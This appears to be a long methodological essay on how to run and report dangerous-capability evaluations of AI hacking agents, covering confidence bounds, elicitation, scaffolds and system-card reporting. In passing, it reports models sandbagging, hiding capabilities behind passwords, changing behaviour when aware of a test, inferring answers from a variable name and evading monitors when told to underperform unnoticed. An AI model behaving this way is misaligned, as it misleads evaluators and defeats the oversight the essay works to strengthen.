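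The evaluator should therefore publish the count for every task and apply p0 to each dangerous task separately. But the highest count in a suite is partly luck. If an agent had a 1% success rate on all 40 tasks, about four of them would show at least one success in ten runs, and a reader might mistake those four for special weaknesses. The evaluator can find out which rates are really high by rerunning the tasks with the most successes and analyzing only the new runs.

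A random suite may also contain no task the agent can solve. If the agent can solve one in 40 tasks in the wider population, a random suite of 40 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and the evaluator would need 119 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. When the purpose is to find out whether any serious attack is possible, security experts who pick the tasks the agent is most likely to solve will probably find one sooner than random sampling would. The average over these tasks does not measure performance on typical networks, so the evaluator should report it separately from the results of the random sample.

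## Whether a failure belongs to the agent or to the test setup

An upper confidence bound applies only to the configuration that the evaluator ran. Suppose an agent almost never succeeds in the evaluator's scaffold but succeeds on 20% of runs in a better one that an attacker could build. If 299 runs in the evaluator's scaffold all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.0%, and if 2,995 runs all fail, it is 0.10%. Both bounds are correct for that scaffold but far below the attacker's success rate. Ten runs in the better scaffold would have had an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

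The evaluator's estimate can therefore miss the attacker's success rate for two reasons:

attacker's rate − estimated rate = elicitation error + sampling error

Sampling error is the true rate in the tested configuration minus the estimate, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Elicitation is the effort to find the configuration in which a model performs a task best. Elicitation error is the rate an attacker could achieve minus the true rate in the tested configuration. It can come from a vague prompt, a missing tool, an unsuitable scaffold or too small a token budget. It can also arise because anyone with the model's weights can train it further on similar tasks. More runs in the same configuration leave this error unchanged.

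### How much the setup changes the score

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The benchmark's team then corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible, which raised the score to 95%. With 45 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval around the original 42% is about 29% to 57%, which excludes both later scores.

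*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that no scaffold was best for every model on a corrected version with 39 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% | 82% |

An evaluator who ran everything in CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was about twice as good as GPT-5.4, but the two models were about equal in their developers' scaffolds. Reasoning settings also differed between some of these runs, so the scaffold may not explain every gap. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent fell from 36 points on the original benchmark to 8 on the corrected one, although the tasks also changed between the two versions.

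Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's assistant tasks. Stronger models did not depend less on their scaffolds, contrary to the study's preregistered prediction. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, the largest gap in the study. A software defect had ruined some runs, mostly in the better scaffolds, and counting those runs as failures would have halved the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for part of the gap.

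A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled datasets, so neither was clearly better. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. Elicitation error thus depends on the model, scaffold and tasks, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction.

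### A protocol for elicitation

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and tries to make it more systematic. AISI groups its practices by theme, but an evaluator working on a hacking agent would follow them in roughly this order:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the model in a plain scaffold with a simple prompt.
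2. Decide how to analyse the results, for example by comparing success rates on the same tasks with and without a new tool.
3. Run a small pilot, which can reveal broken tools and faulty graders before they waste much money.
4. Keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final result, and consider how the two sets differ.
5. Look for egregious failures and fix them. An agent might, for instance, call a tool in the wrong format on every turn.
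6. Give the model suitable tools and work through the prompting techniques that could help, including asking it to reason step by step. The evaluator can also have it write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work.
7. Report what failed as well as what worked, in a consistent format, so that colleagues do not repeat the same experiments.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For the fourth step, it recommends three separate sets of tasks. Evaluators experiment freely on two to five tasks, tune the configuration on 70% to 80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the configuration is final. They should also check early results against published scores, because a provider may be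 serving a degraded version of the model.

The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they suit large question sets better than small suites of agent tasks. If an evaluator with 40 hacking tasks keeps nine for the final test and the agent solves none, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks it can solve is 28%. With 20 final tasks, the bound would be 14%. To support a claim that an agent cannot do something, it is probably better to tune on fewer tasks and keep more for the final test.

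METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) distinguish real failures from spurious ones, such as those caused by a fault in the test. The guidelines allow evaluators to correct a spurious failure at any stage, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. Evaluators should try to fix the causes of real failures during tuning, but should not correct any that occur in the final test.

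It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the test setup caused a failure. In one CORE-Bench task, Nadgir and colleagues found that the links to the data pointed to a missing folder. GPT-5.4 searched the web instead and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Opus 4.6, using the same scaffold, repaired the links and solved the task. The broken links were still a fault in the test, even though one agent got past them. When Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, it calculated the right answer to the same task, but the 45-minute limit expired before the software collected it. That failure is spurious if a real user could have waited another minute, but it should count if the test represents an attacker who would have had only 45 minutes.

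Correcting failures can only raise a score, so evaluators should inspect successes just as carefully. When METR compared scaffolds, its staff found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and they rescored those answers. They also searched all the runs for cheating.

### Why the best score is too high

Elicitation can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs each one 20 times. Some will score higher than others by luck, and the best score will be 46% on average. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. The table shows the average best score when every configuration's true rate is 30%.

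| Runs per configuration | Best of 3 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 62% |
| 20 | 39% | 46% |
| 100 | 34% | 37% |

For n runs of each configuration, the average best score is approximately

p + m × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where m is about 0.85 for three configurations and 1.54 for ten. Trying more configurations makes the inflation worse, and running each one more often reduces it.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in systems that repeatedly generate candidate rewrites and keep the one with the highest score. The researchers compared scores on the items used for selection with scores on 600 others. In nine settings, with 8 to 256 items for selection, the selection scores were inflated by about as much as a model of random noise predicted.

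As with the highest-scoring tasks in a suite, the evaluator should run the best configuration again and report only the new runs. In the example, these would average 30%. Fresh runs on the same tasks remove the luck, but the configuration may still suit those tasks unusually well. A prompt that tells the agent to check the mail server first could help on every network in the tuning set and on few others, so the fresh runs should use held-out tasks. If the evaluator dislikes the result and resumes tuning, those tasks are no longer held out, and the next final test needs new ones.

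A statistical correction takes less compute than new runs. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests one for leaderboards and finds that it reduces the inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank. Fresh runs are safer for a single dangerous task, where a few extra successes can change a decision.

### When the best configuration is the right target

An attacker can also try many configurations and keep the one that works best, so a claim about danger should concern the highest true success rate among the configurations an attacker could plausibly build. The average over configurations would underestimate this rate, since it includes bad configurations that a capable attacker has no reason to use. Using the highest observed score would overestimate it, because the configuration that scores highest has usually also been lucky (the winner's curse).

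For a negative claim, the evaluator can calculate a 95% upper bound for each configuration and report the largest. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of configurations, for the same reason that no correction is needed when a release decision requires every capability to pass.

Suppose the evaluator can make 300 runs and has ten scaffolds to test. If 30 runs in each scaffold all fail, the best scaffold's success rate is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If all 300 runs are in one scaffold and fail, that scaffold's rate is below 1.0% at the same confidence, but the evaluator learns nothing about the other nine. A sensible compromise is to make a few runs in each scaffold, then most of the remaining runs in the one that got furthest. Only the scaffolds with many runs will then have tight bounds, so the report should give each scaffold's bound.

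Attackers may use different scaffolds for different targets. Nadgir and colleagues found that, for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, every task was solved with at least one of three scaffolds. Some of this gain comes from having three attempts instead of one. To measure the benefit of switching scaffolds, an evaluator would have to compare this result with three runs in the best single scaffold.

An agent's maximum performance is the wrong thing to measure when the people in the threat model could not achieve it. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. An evaluator who uses an elaborate multi-agent scaffold may learn what a government could do with a model, but little about what a teenager could do with it. The maximum should also exclude any configuration that works only because the evaluator already knew the answers to the test.

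### Would the test have detected a capable model?

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". An evaluator can investigate it with a positive control, a case where the ability is known to exist and the test should find it. A reference solution is a positive control for the task, because it shows that success was possible. To check that the prompts and scaffold can bring out the ability in a capable model, the evaluator also needs to test them on a model known to have it.

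*The Elicitation Game* describes language models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the capability is there, they can measure how often an elicitation technique recovers it without the password. If a technique fails on these models, its failure on a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Success on these models is weaker evidence of how the technique will perform on a new one, because a capability hidden in this way may be easier to recover than one that nobody has found the right prompt for.

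Kaur turns the results of such controls into a measure of how much a failed test is worth. Let q1 be the chance that the procedure gets a success from a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. The discrimination of one trial, in bits, is

κ = |log₂[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]|

This puts the likelihood ratio for a null result on a logarithmic scale, so each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. The first two rows of the table give the earlier example of skilled testers in bits.

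| q1 | q0 | Failed trials | Evidence | Odds of danger divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 0 bits | 1 |

In the last row, the procedure succeeds equally often against acceptable and dangerous models, so a failure gives no evidence about which kind the evaluator has. In a hacking test with a reliable grader, q0 is usually close to zero, because a model without the skill will hardly ever take over a network by luck. The usual problem in such a test is a low q1.

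Weak elicitation limits q1, the probability that a capable model succeeds at least once in n runs. Suppose a team finds a workable configuration for 60% of capable models, and an agent in such a configuration succeeds on 20% of runs. For the other 40% of models, every run fails. Then q1 is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which stays below 0.6 however many runs the team does.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound for this configuration | q1 | Evidence if q0 = 0 |
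|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 54% | 1.1 bits |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60% | 1.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60% | 1.3 bits |

Going from 30 to 1,000 failed runs lowers the upper bound by a factor of about 30 but hardly changes the evidence about the model. Someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being capable should still give it a 29% chance after 1,000 failures. If a second team started from scratch and also failed, and the two teams' chances of finding a workable configuration were independent, that figure would fall to 14%. Thirty runs by the second team would add more evidence than the first team's last 970 runs.

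The strength of the evidence is uncertain because q1 is an estimate. If q1 were 55% instead of 90%, with q0 still at 10%, one failed trial would provide 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An evaluator who can only put an upper limit on q0 should use that limit in the formula, which gives a cautious value for the evidence.

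Repetition also does not correct for deliberate underperformance, because a model can hold back on every run.

### Leaving a margin for later improvements

Even good elicitation is limited to the methods available at the time of the test. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times as much compute would have. A developer who knows how the success rate on a task rises with training compute could therefore estimate the rate for a model trained with 20 times as much, and use that estimate for the release decision.

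Another approach is to apply gains measured in the past. METR (2024) measured how much improvements made after training add on a set of agent tasks. Gains in percentage points do not transfer well to rare successes, so odds are a better measure. GPT-5.4's rise from 51% to 95% on CORE-Bench multiplied its odds of success by about 18. If p0 is 1% and a future scaffold could bring a similar gain, the agent's success rate today must be below about 0.057%. Showing that takes about 5,200 clean runs instead of 299.

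Few evaluators could pay for that, and the multiplier might still be too small. Starace's results don't suggest that a gain measured on an old model is an upper limit for a stronger one. Multiplying also fails if the agent scores zero because it lacks an essential tool, since any multiple of zero is zero.

Making the task easier often takes less work than improving the scaffold. The evaluator can give the agent a map of the network, or start it just before the hardest stage. If the agent still fails reliably, a future scaffold would have to provide more help than this before the agent became likely to complete the full attack. The help should resemble the scaffold improvements that seem most plausible. The evaluator should also test the agent without the help, since extra information can mislead it.

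An evaluator can also base a margin on a trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the risk from further development by aggressively extrapolating its time-horizon measure over the next six months. If the time horizon doubled every four months, for example, a six-month margin would be a factor of 2.8. METR also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on information from OpenAI. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend.

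The margin has to cover any improvements people might make before someone can test the model again and act on the result. A developer who controls access might need six months to do that. If the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model after a worse result, so the margin has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as they use it.

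## What to report and what is reported now

Readers outside a laboratory can check an upper bound, a cost per success or a safety margin only if the evaluator publishes the numbers behind it. Developers publish most of their numbers in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators such as AISI and Irregular publish their own reports.

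McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, criticized these documents for often leaving out basic details of how developers ran their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had disclosed. One of its entries, on hacking, lists a company's eight challenges, the agent's setup, the benchmarks and the scores used for comparison, but not how many times the company repeated a run.

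### What the newest reports contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of tasks and the scoring rule for most of its hacking tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any attempt lets it run its own code. Astra scored 100%, but so would a model that succeeded in only one of its five attempts at each flaw. Astra's success rate per attempt could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, a difference that matters if the attacker has only one chance.

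The card also warns that the ExploitBench score may be too high because Astra could have seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. Details like this are more useful to readers than a more precise score would be.

In SRE-Bench, another test in the card, models must work out what a program does without its source code. Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. If results on the same program have a correlation of 0.3, the suite is equivalent to about 54 independent tasks. The 30-point gap is still convincing with 54 tasks, but a five-point gap would not be.

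Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in which the model attacks current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The report does not state the number of runs per challenge, the budget or an uncertainty interval, although Irregular has urged evaluators to report what they spent on unsolved tasks.

AISI's results on its simulated network Zero Energy are easier to interpret. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. Eleven successes in 11 runs put the success rate above 76% at 95% confidence, but if a twelfth run started and didn't finish, counting it as a failure would reduce the lower bound to 66%.

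*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, quotes results from a biology exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. In one scenario, 13 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, and in the other, 14 said so. If the participants were independent, the 95% interval around 13 of 16 would be 57% to 93%. Some of them worked in teams, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The figure also measures what participants believed about their own abilities.

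| Test | Tasks | Runs per task and k | Budget or cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | 5 runs, best result counts | Several levels of reasoning effort | Successes out of five for each flaw |
| SRE-Bench | 262 files from 19 programs | 4 runs, pass@1 and pass@4 | Tokens added up over the 4 runs | An interval that allows for shared programs |
| FrontierCyber | 226 real targets | Not stated | Not stated | Runs, budget and interval |
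| Zero Energy | 1 network | 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra | Median of $168 and 15.4 hours | Results on other networks of this kind |
| Mythos 5.2 biology exercise | 2 scenarios | 16 participants each | 16 hours | The score that would trigger more safeguards |

Reports give confidence intervals less often than counts. OpenAI's card includes 95% confidence intervals for its results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but its text gives the hacking results as counts and percentages without intervals. Astra solved ten of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, which are based on the kinds of software in OpenAI's internal systems. If those 22 are a fair sample of similar challenges, the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's success rate on such challenges is 27% to 65%.

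Some newer reporting practices are worth copying. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that inform each capability threshold separately from those included only for information. If OpenAI sorted the tests before seeing the results, this makes it harder to choose the decisive test afterward. The GPT-6 Astra card has a public change log, which records that OpenAI corrected scores on a medical benchmark after finding a misconfiguration.

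A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of this awareness influencing a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. Those audits concern behavior, not capability, but the lack of such an estimate would also weaken a null result in a hacking test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could escape detection by the company's monitors when told to underperform without being noticed.

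### What seven failures exclude

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This accurately describes the test, but a reader might take it to mean that Astra cannot break into well-defended systems, which is a much stronger claim.

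Irregular does not state the number of runs, so the table shows what the seven failures would rule out at 95% confidence for several possible run counts.

| Runs per challenge, all failed | Upper bound for the easiest of the seven | Upper bound for the average of the seven | Upper bound for the average over similar targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 45% | 8.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 26% | 4.2% | 35% |
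| 100 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 35% |

The last column never changes because more runs on the same seven targets do not add targets. If Astra could always break into a third of all hardened systems and never into the others, about 6% of random samples of seven would contain no vulnerable systems. To show that Astra succeeds against fewer than 5% of such systems on average, Irregular would need 59 Elite challenges without a success. This also assumes a random sample, and nobody has a list of all hardened systems to draw from.

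The seven failures are also weak evidence that Elite challenges are harder for Astra than the rest. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, so the predicted order of difficulty was already wrong for Medium and Hard. If Astra were as likely to solve an Elite challenge as a Medium one, it would fail all seven about 8% of the time. Sol's success rate on Hard challenges was 17%, and at that rate it would fail all seven about 27% of the time.

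OpenAI's tests on hardened software had a different result. Experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, and supervised it only for safety and to validate its findings. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular's tests did not allow access to the public internet. According to OpenAI, Astra found previously unknown flaws in the kernel and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. Its first attack on the browser worked after 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

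The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different. But they show that readers should infer little about hardened targets in general from the seven failures. OpenAI rightly classified Astra as having reached Critical, the company's highest level of hacking capability.

Other evaluators have drawn stronger conclusions from similar evidence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power. They argue that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely rigorous evidence that the model can't do it at a rate that matters.

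AISI's negative result for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy should be reported the same way. If the model made 12 attempts, as many as GPT-6.2 Astra had, and all of them failed, the upper bound on its success rate would be 22%.

### Thresholds written in words

These calculations cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold that has no number. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. "Many" could mean ten systems or half of them, and the definition sets no required success rate for attacks. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. That definition doesn't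 include a success rate either.

When a threshold is vague, the default decision matters more. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. Developers should respond this way when a test fails to support a negative claim, because a lack of proof that a model is dangerous is a poor reason to treat it as safe.

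Mowshowitz's review contains two disputes that a numerical cutoff might have settled. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, partly because expert graders scored no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Anthropic also judged that the model had not reached a threshold for autonomous AI research. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Both sides could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the model reached the threshold.

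OpenAI does set provisional numerical thresholds to test for its Critical level in biology, one for each of four prediction tasks based on laboratory data.

| Task | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Version trained not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how well altered virus shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given |
| Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predict which mammals' cells certain bat viruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
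| Predict mutations as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

This layout lets a reader see how far Astra fell short on each task. The closest result, on virus shells, used 1,100 test sequences, so its standard error from the choice of sequences is only about 0.02, too small to explain the gap of 0.072. But Astra writes a new analysis each time it attempts the task, and the score could vary between attempts, so readers also need the spread across repeated runs.

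The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI based the last three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary and expects them to change. Publishing them early is still worthwhile because experts can debate whether 0.60 is the right threshold before a model reaches it.

Readers also need to know what score guessing would get, as a test that OpenAI has since retired shows. Each problem gave the model five proteins designed to bind to the same target, only one of which did. Astra scored 0.0% and Sol 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%, but picking one protein at random would score 20%. Astra was not told how many of the five were binders, so it may have named several, or none. A score so far below guessing probably reflects the form of its answers more than its knowledge of biology. OpenAI says it dropped the test for another reason, which is that some earlier versions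 of the model inferred the number of binders from a variable name containing "single_true".

### What the standards ask for

STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, comes closest to filling these gaps. They wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and they think others could extend it to hacking fairly easily.

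Two of the questions on the checklist concern statistics directly. One asks for representative figures, such as the mean and maximum score, and the other for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs. Several more would help a reader judge a negative claim:

- which results would rule a capability in or out
- which elicitation techniques the evaluators used, and which safeguards were active
- how the model did under other test conditions
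- what would falsify the conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered this in advance
- how long they had to interpret the results before release.

McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard grades how well tests are reported, not how good they are. A report could therefore satisfy the question on uncertainty with five failed runs and an upper bound of 45% on the success rate. The checklist does not say how many runs are enough. It also has no separate question about the token budget or k, so evaluators of agents should add both.

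The US government's guidance covers agents but is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, wrote the draft for voluntary use. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. It applies only to automated benchmarks, so it does not cover expert-supervised attacks like those on the browser and the kernel. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistical models.

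The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Evaluators can hardly make an evaluation reproducible without repeating runs, but the Code sets no minimum number of runs and no confidence level.

Two other documents help more with planning a test than with reporting it. The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments gives no way to calculate p0. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives percentages for tuning and final tasks, but not the number of runs a negative claim needs.

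Together, these documents cover most of what a reader needs to know about a test, except whether it was large enough to support the claim. More detailed advice would not be enough. Fuzzing researchers have had specific advice since 2018, yet most of the later papers in one large review still reported no statistical test. Compliance would probably improve faster if developers rejected outside evaluators' negative findings that lacked an upper bound, and if regulators did the same with developers' negative findings.

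### Reasons for publishing less

A detailed report can help attackers. OpenAI and Irregular withhold technical details of the flaws that Astra found, because people may still be running the vulnerable software. That is sensible, but attackers can't learn how an attack works from the number of runs and successes or the token budget. Reporting a very low cost per success might attract criminals to a model, but so would a headline that it beat a government's hardest hacking test.

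When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing a statement from that party in the report. The statement should confirm the counts and the bound as well as the general quality of the test. If it says only that an independent body reviewed the evaluation, readers can't tell whether that body saw five runs or 500.

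If an evaluator publishes whole tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing one example task and reporting the results for each of the others under a code name.

Reporting the runs an evaluator has already made costs almost nothing, since the software that launches them can also write the table. Making more runs costs money. At the median price of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 12 runs cost about $2,000 and 299 cost about $50,000. Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones, so a null result from the same number of runs would cost even more. A developer can reasonably decide that this is too much, but it should then publish the weaker bound from the runs it paid for.

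**Release deadlines.** McCaslin and colleagues observe that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

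SecureBio's work shows the value and limits of a short test. An early version of the model, tested without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The finding probably made the model safer, but the earlier refusal results no longer described the version nearest to release, which SecureBio had one week left to test.

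In such a week, human review can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. If each run takes 15 hours and 50 agents can run at once, the evaluator can complete about 500 runs in seven days. But someone has to read transcripts, replay successes, check the grader and decide whether an odd failure came from the agent or the network. An evaluator short of time should write the claim, the decision rule and the reporting template before access begins and, once it has begun, spend the time on these checks.

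If some checks are unfinished on release day, the developer can list them in the report and promise a date for completing them. OpenAI's change log shows that a developer can revise a card after publication. But a correction is of little use once the model's weights are public.

### A minimum reporting list

An evaluator who can publish only one thing should publish the number of successes and runs for each task, since readers can calculate most other statistics from these counts. The full list of what to report is longer, but most of it fits on one page.

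1. **Claim.** The exact claim, the threshold rate p0 with the number of attacker attempts behind it, and the date when the evaluator wrote them down.
2. **Configuration.** The model version, scaffold, prompts, tools, internet access and number of helper agents, and which safeguards were on. This last point matters because two products can share one model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, differ only in their safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.
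3. **Tasks.** How many there are, how the evaluator chose them, what the agent starts with, and which tasks share a network or program.
4. **Runs.** How many the evaluator planned, started, finished and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion and the rule for stopping.
5. **Results.** Successes and runs for each task, with cheating in a separate column.
6. **Uncertainty.** A one-sided bound for a claim about a threshold or a two-sided interval for an estimate, with the method and the confidence level.
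7. **Budget.** The limit per run in tokens and time, the total spent including failures, and the point in each successful run at which the success came.
8. **Repeated attempts.** The value of k for any pass@k figure, and how an attacker would recognize a success.
9. **Checks.** Whether a reference solution worked under the agent's conditions, how the grader did on known answers, and what guessing or ordinary tools would score.
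10. **Elicitation.** The configurations the evaluator tried, the tasks used for tuning, and the result for a reference model known to have the capability.
11. **Test awareness.** Any signs that the model recognized the test or held back, and how the evaluator looked for them.
12. **Limits.** The attackers and conditions that the claim leaves out, the date or event after which someone must repeat the test, and the name of anyone who checked withheld details.

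Items 1 and 4 depend on records that an evaluator cannot recreate honestly afterwards, so they need attention first.

### Two model statements

The positive statement below uses the published results of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. AISI's own version would also name the scaffold, the tools and the limit per run.

> Between November 10 and 13, 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated company network Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, without human help and with its cyber safeguards off. At 95% confidence, its success rate on this network is at least 78%. The median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A setup error gave the agent a head start, so the result applies to the network with that error. It does not show how often the agent would succeed on other networks, or with the public version's safeguards on.

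The negative statement uses the earlier invented case, in which a threshold of 1.05% required 285 clean runs. Here the evaluator planned 302 because the grader might miss up to 5.8% of successes.

> None of 302 planned runs took over the simulated network. At 95% confidence, this configuration succeeds on fewer than 1.0% of runs. If the grader misses 5.8% of successes, the bound is still within the 1.05% threshold. Attackers who make ten independent attempts with this configuration therefore have at most about a 10% chance of succeeding. Each run started from a fresh copy of the network and had a budget of 50 million tokens. All 302 runs finished, and a reference solution worked before the first run and after the last. The scaffold was the best of four that the evaluator tuned on other networks. In the same scaffold, a reference model known to be capable of such attacks succeeded in 9 of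 10 runs. Reviewers read 60 transcripts and found no sign that the agent was holding back. The claim does not cover attackers who keep their progress between attempts, train the model further or build a better scaffold. It lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its tools.
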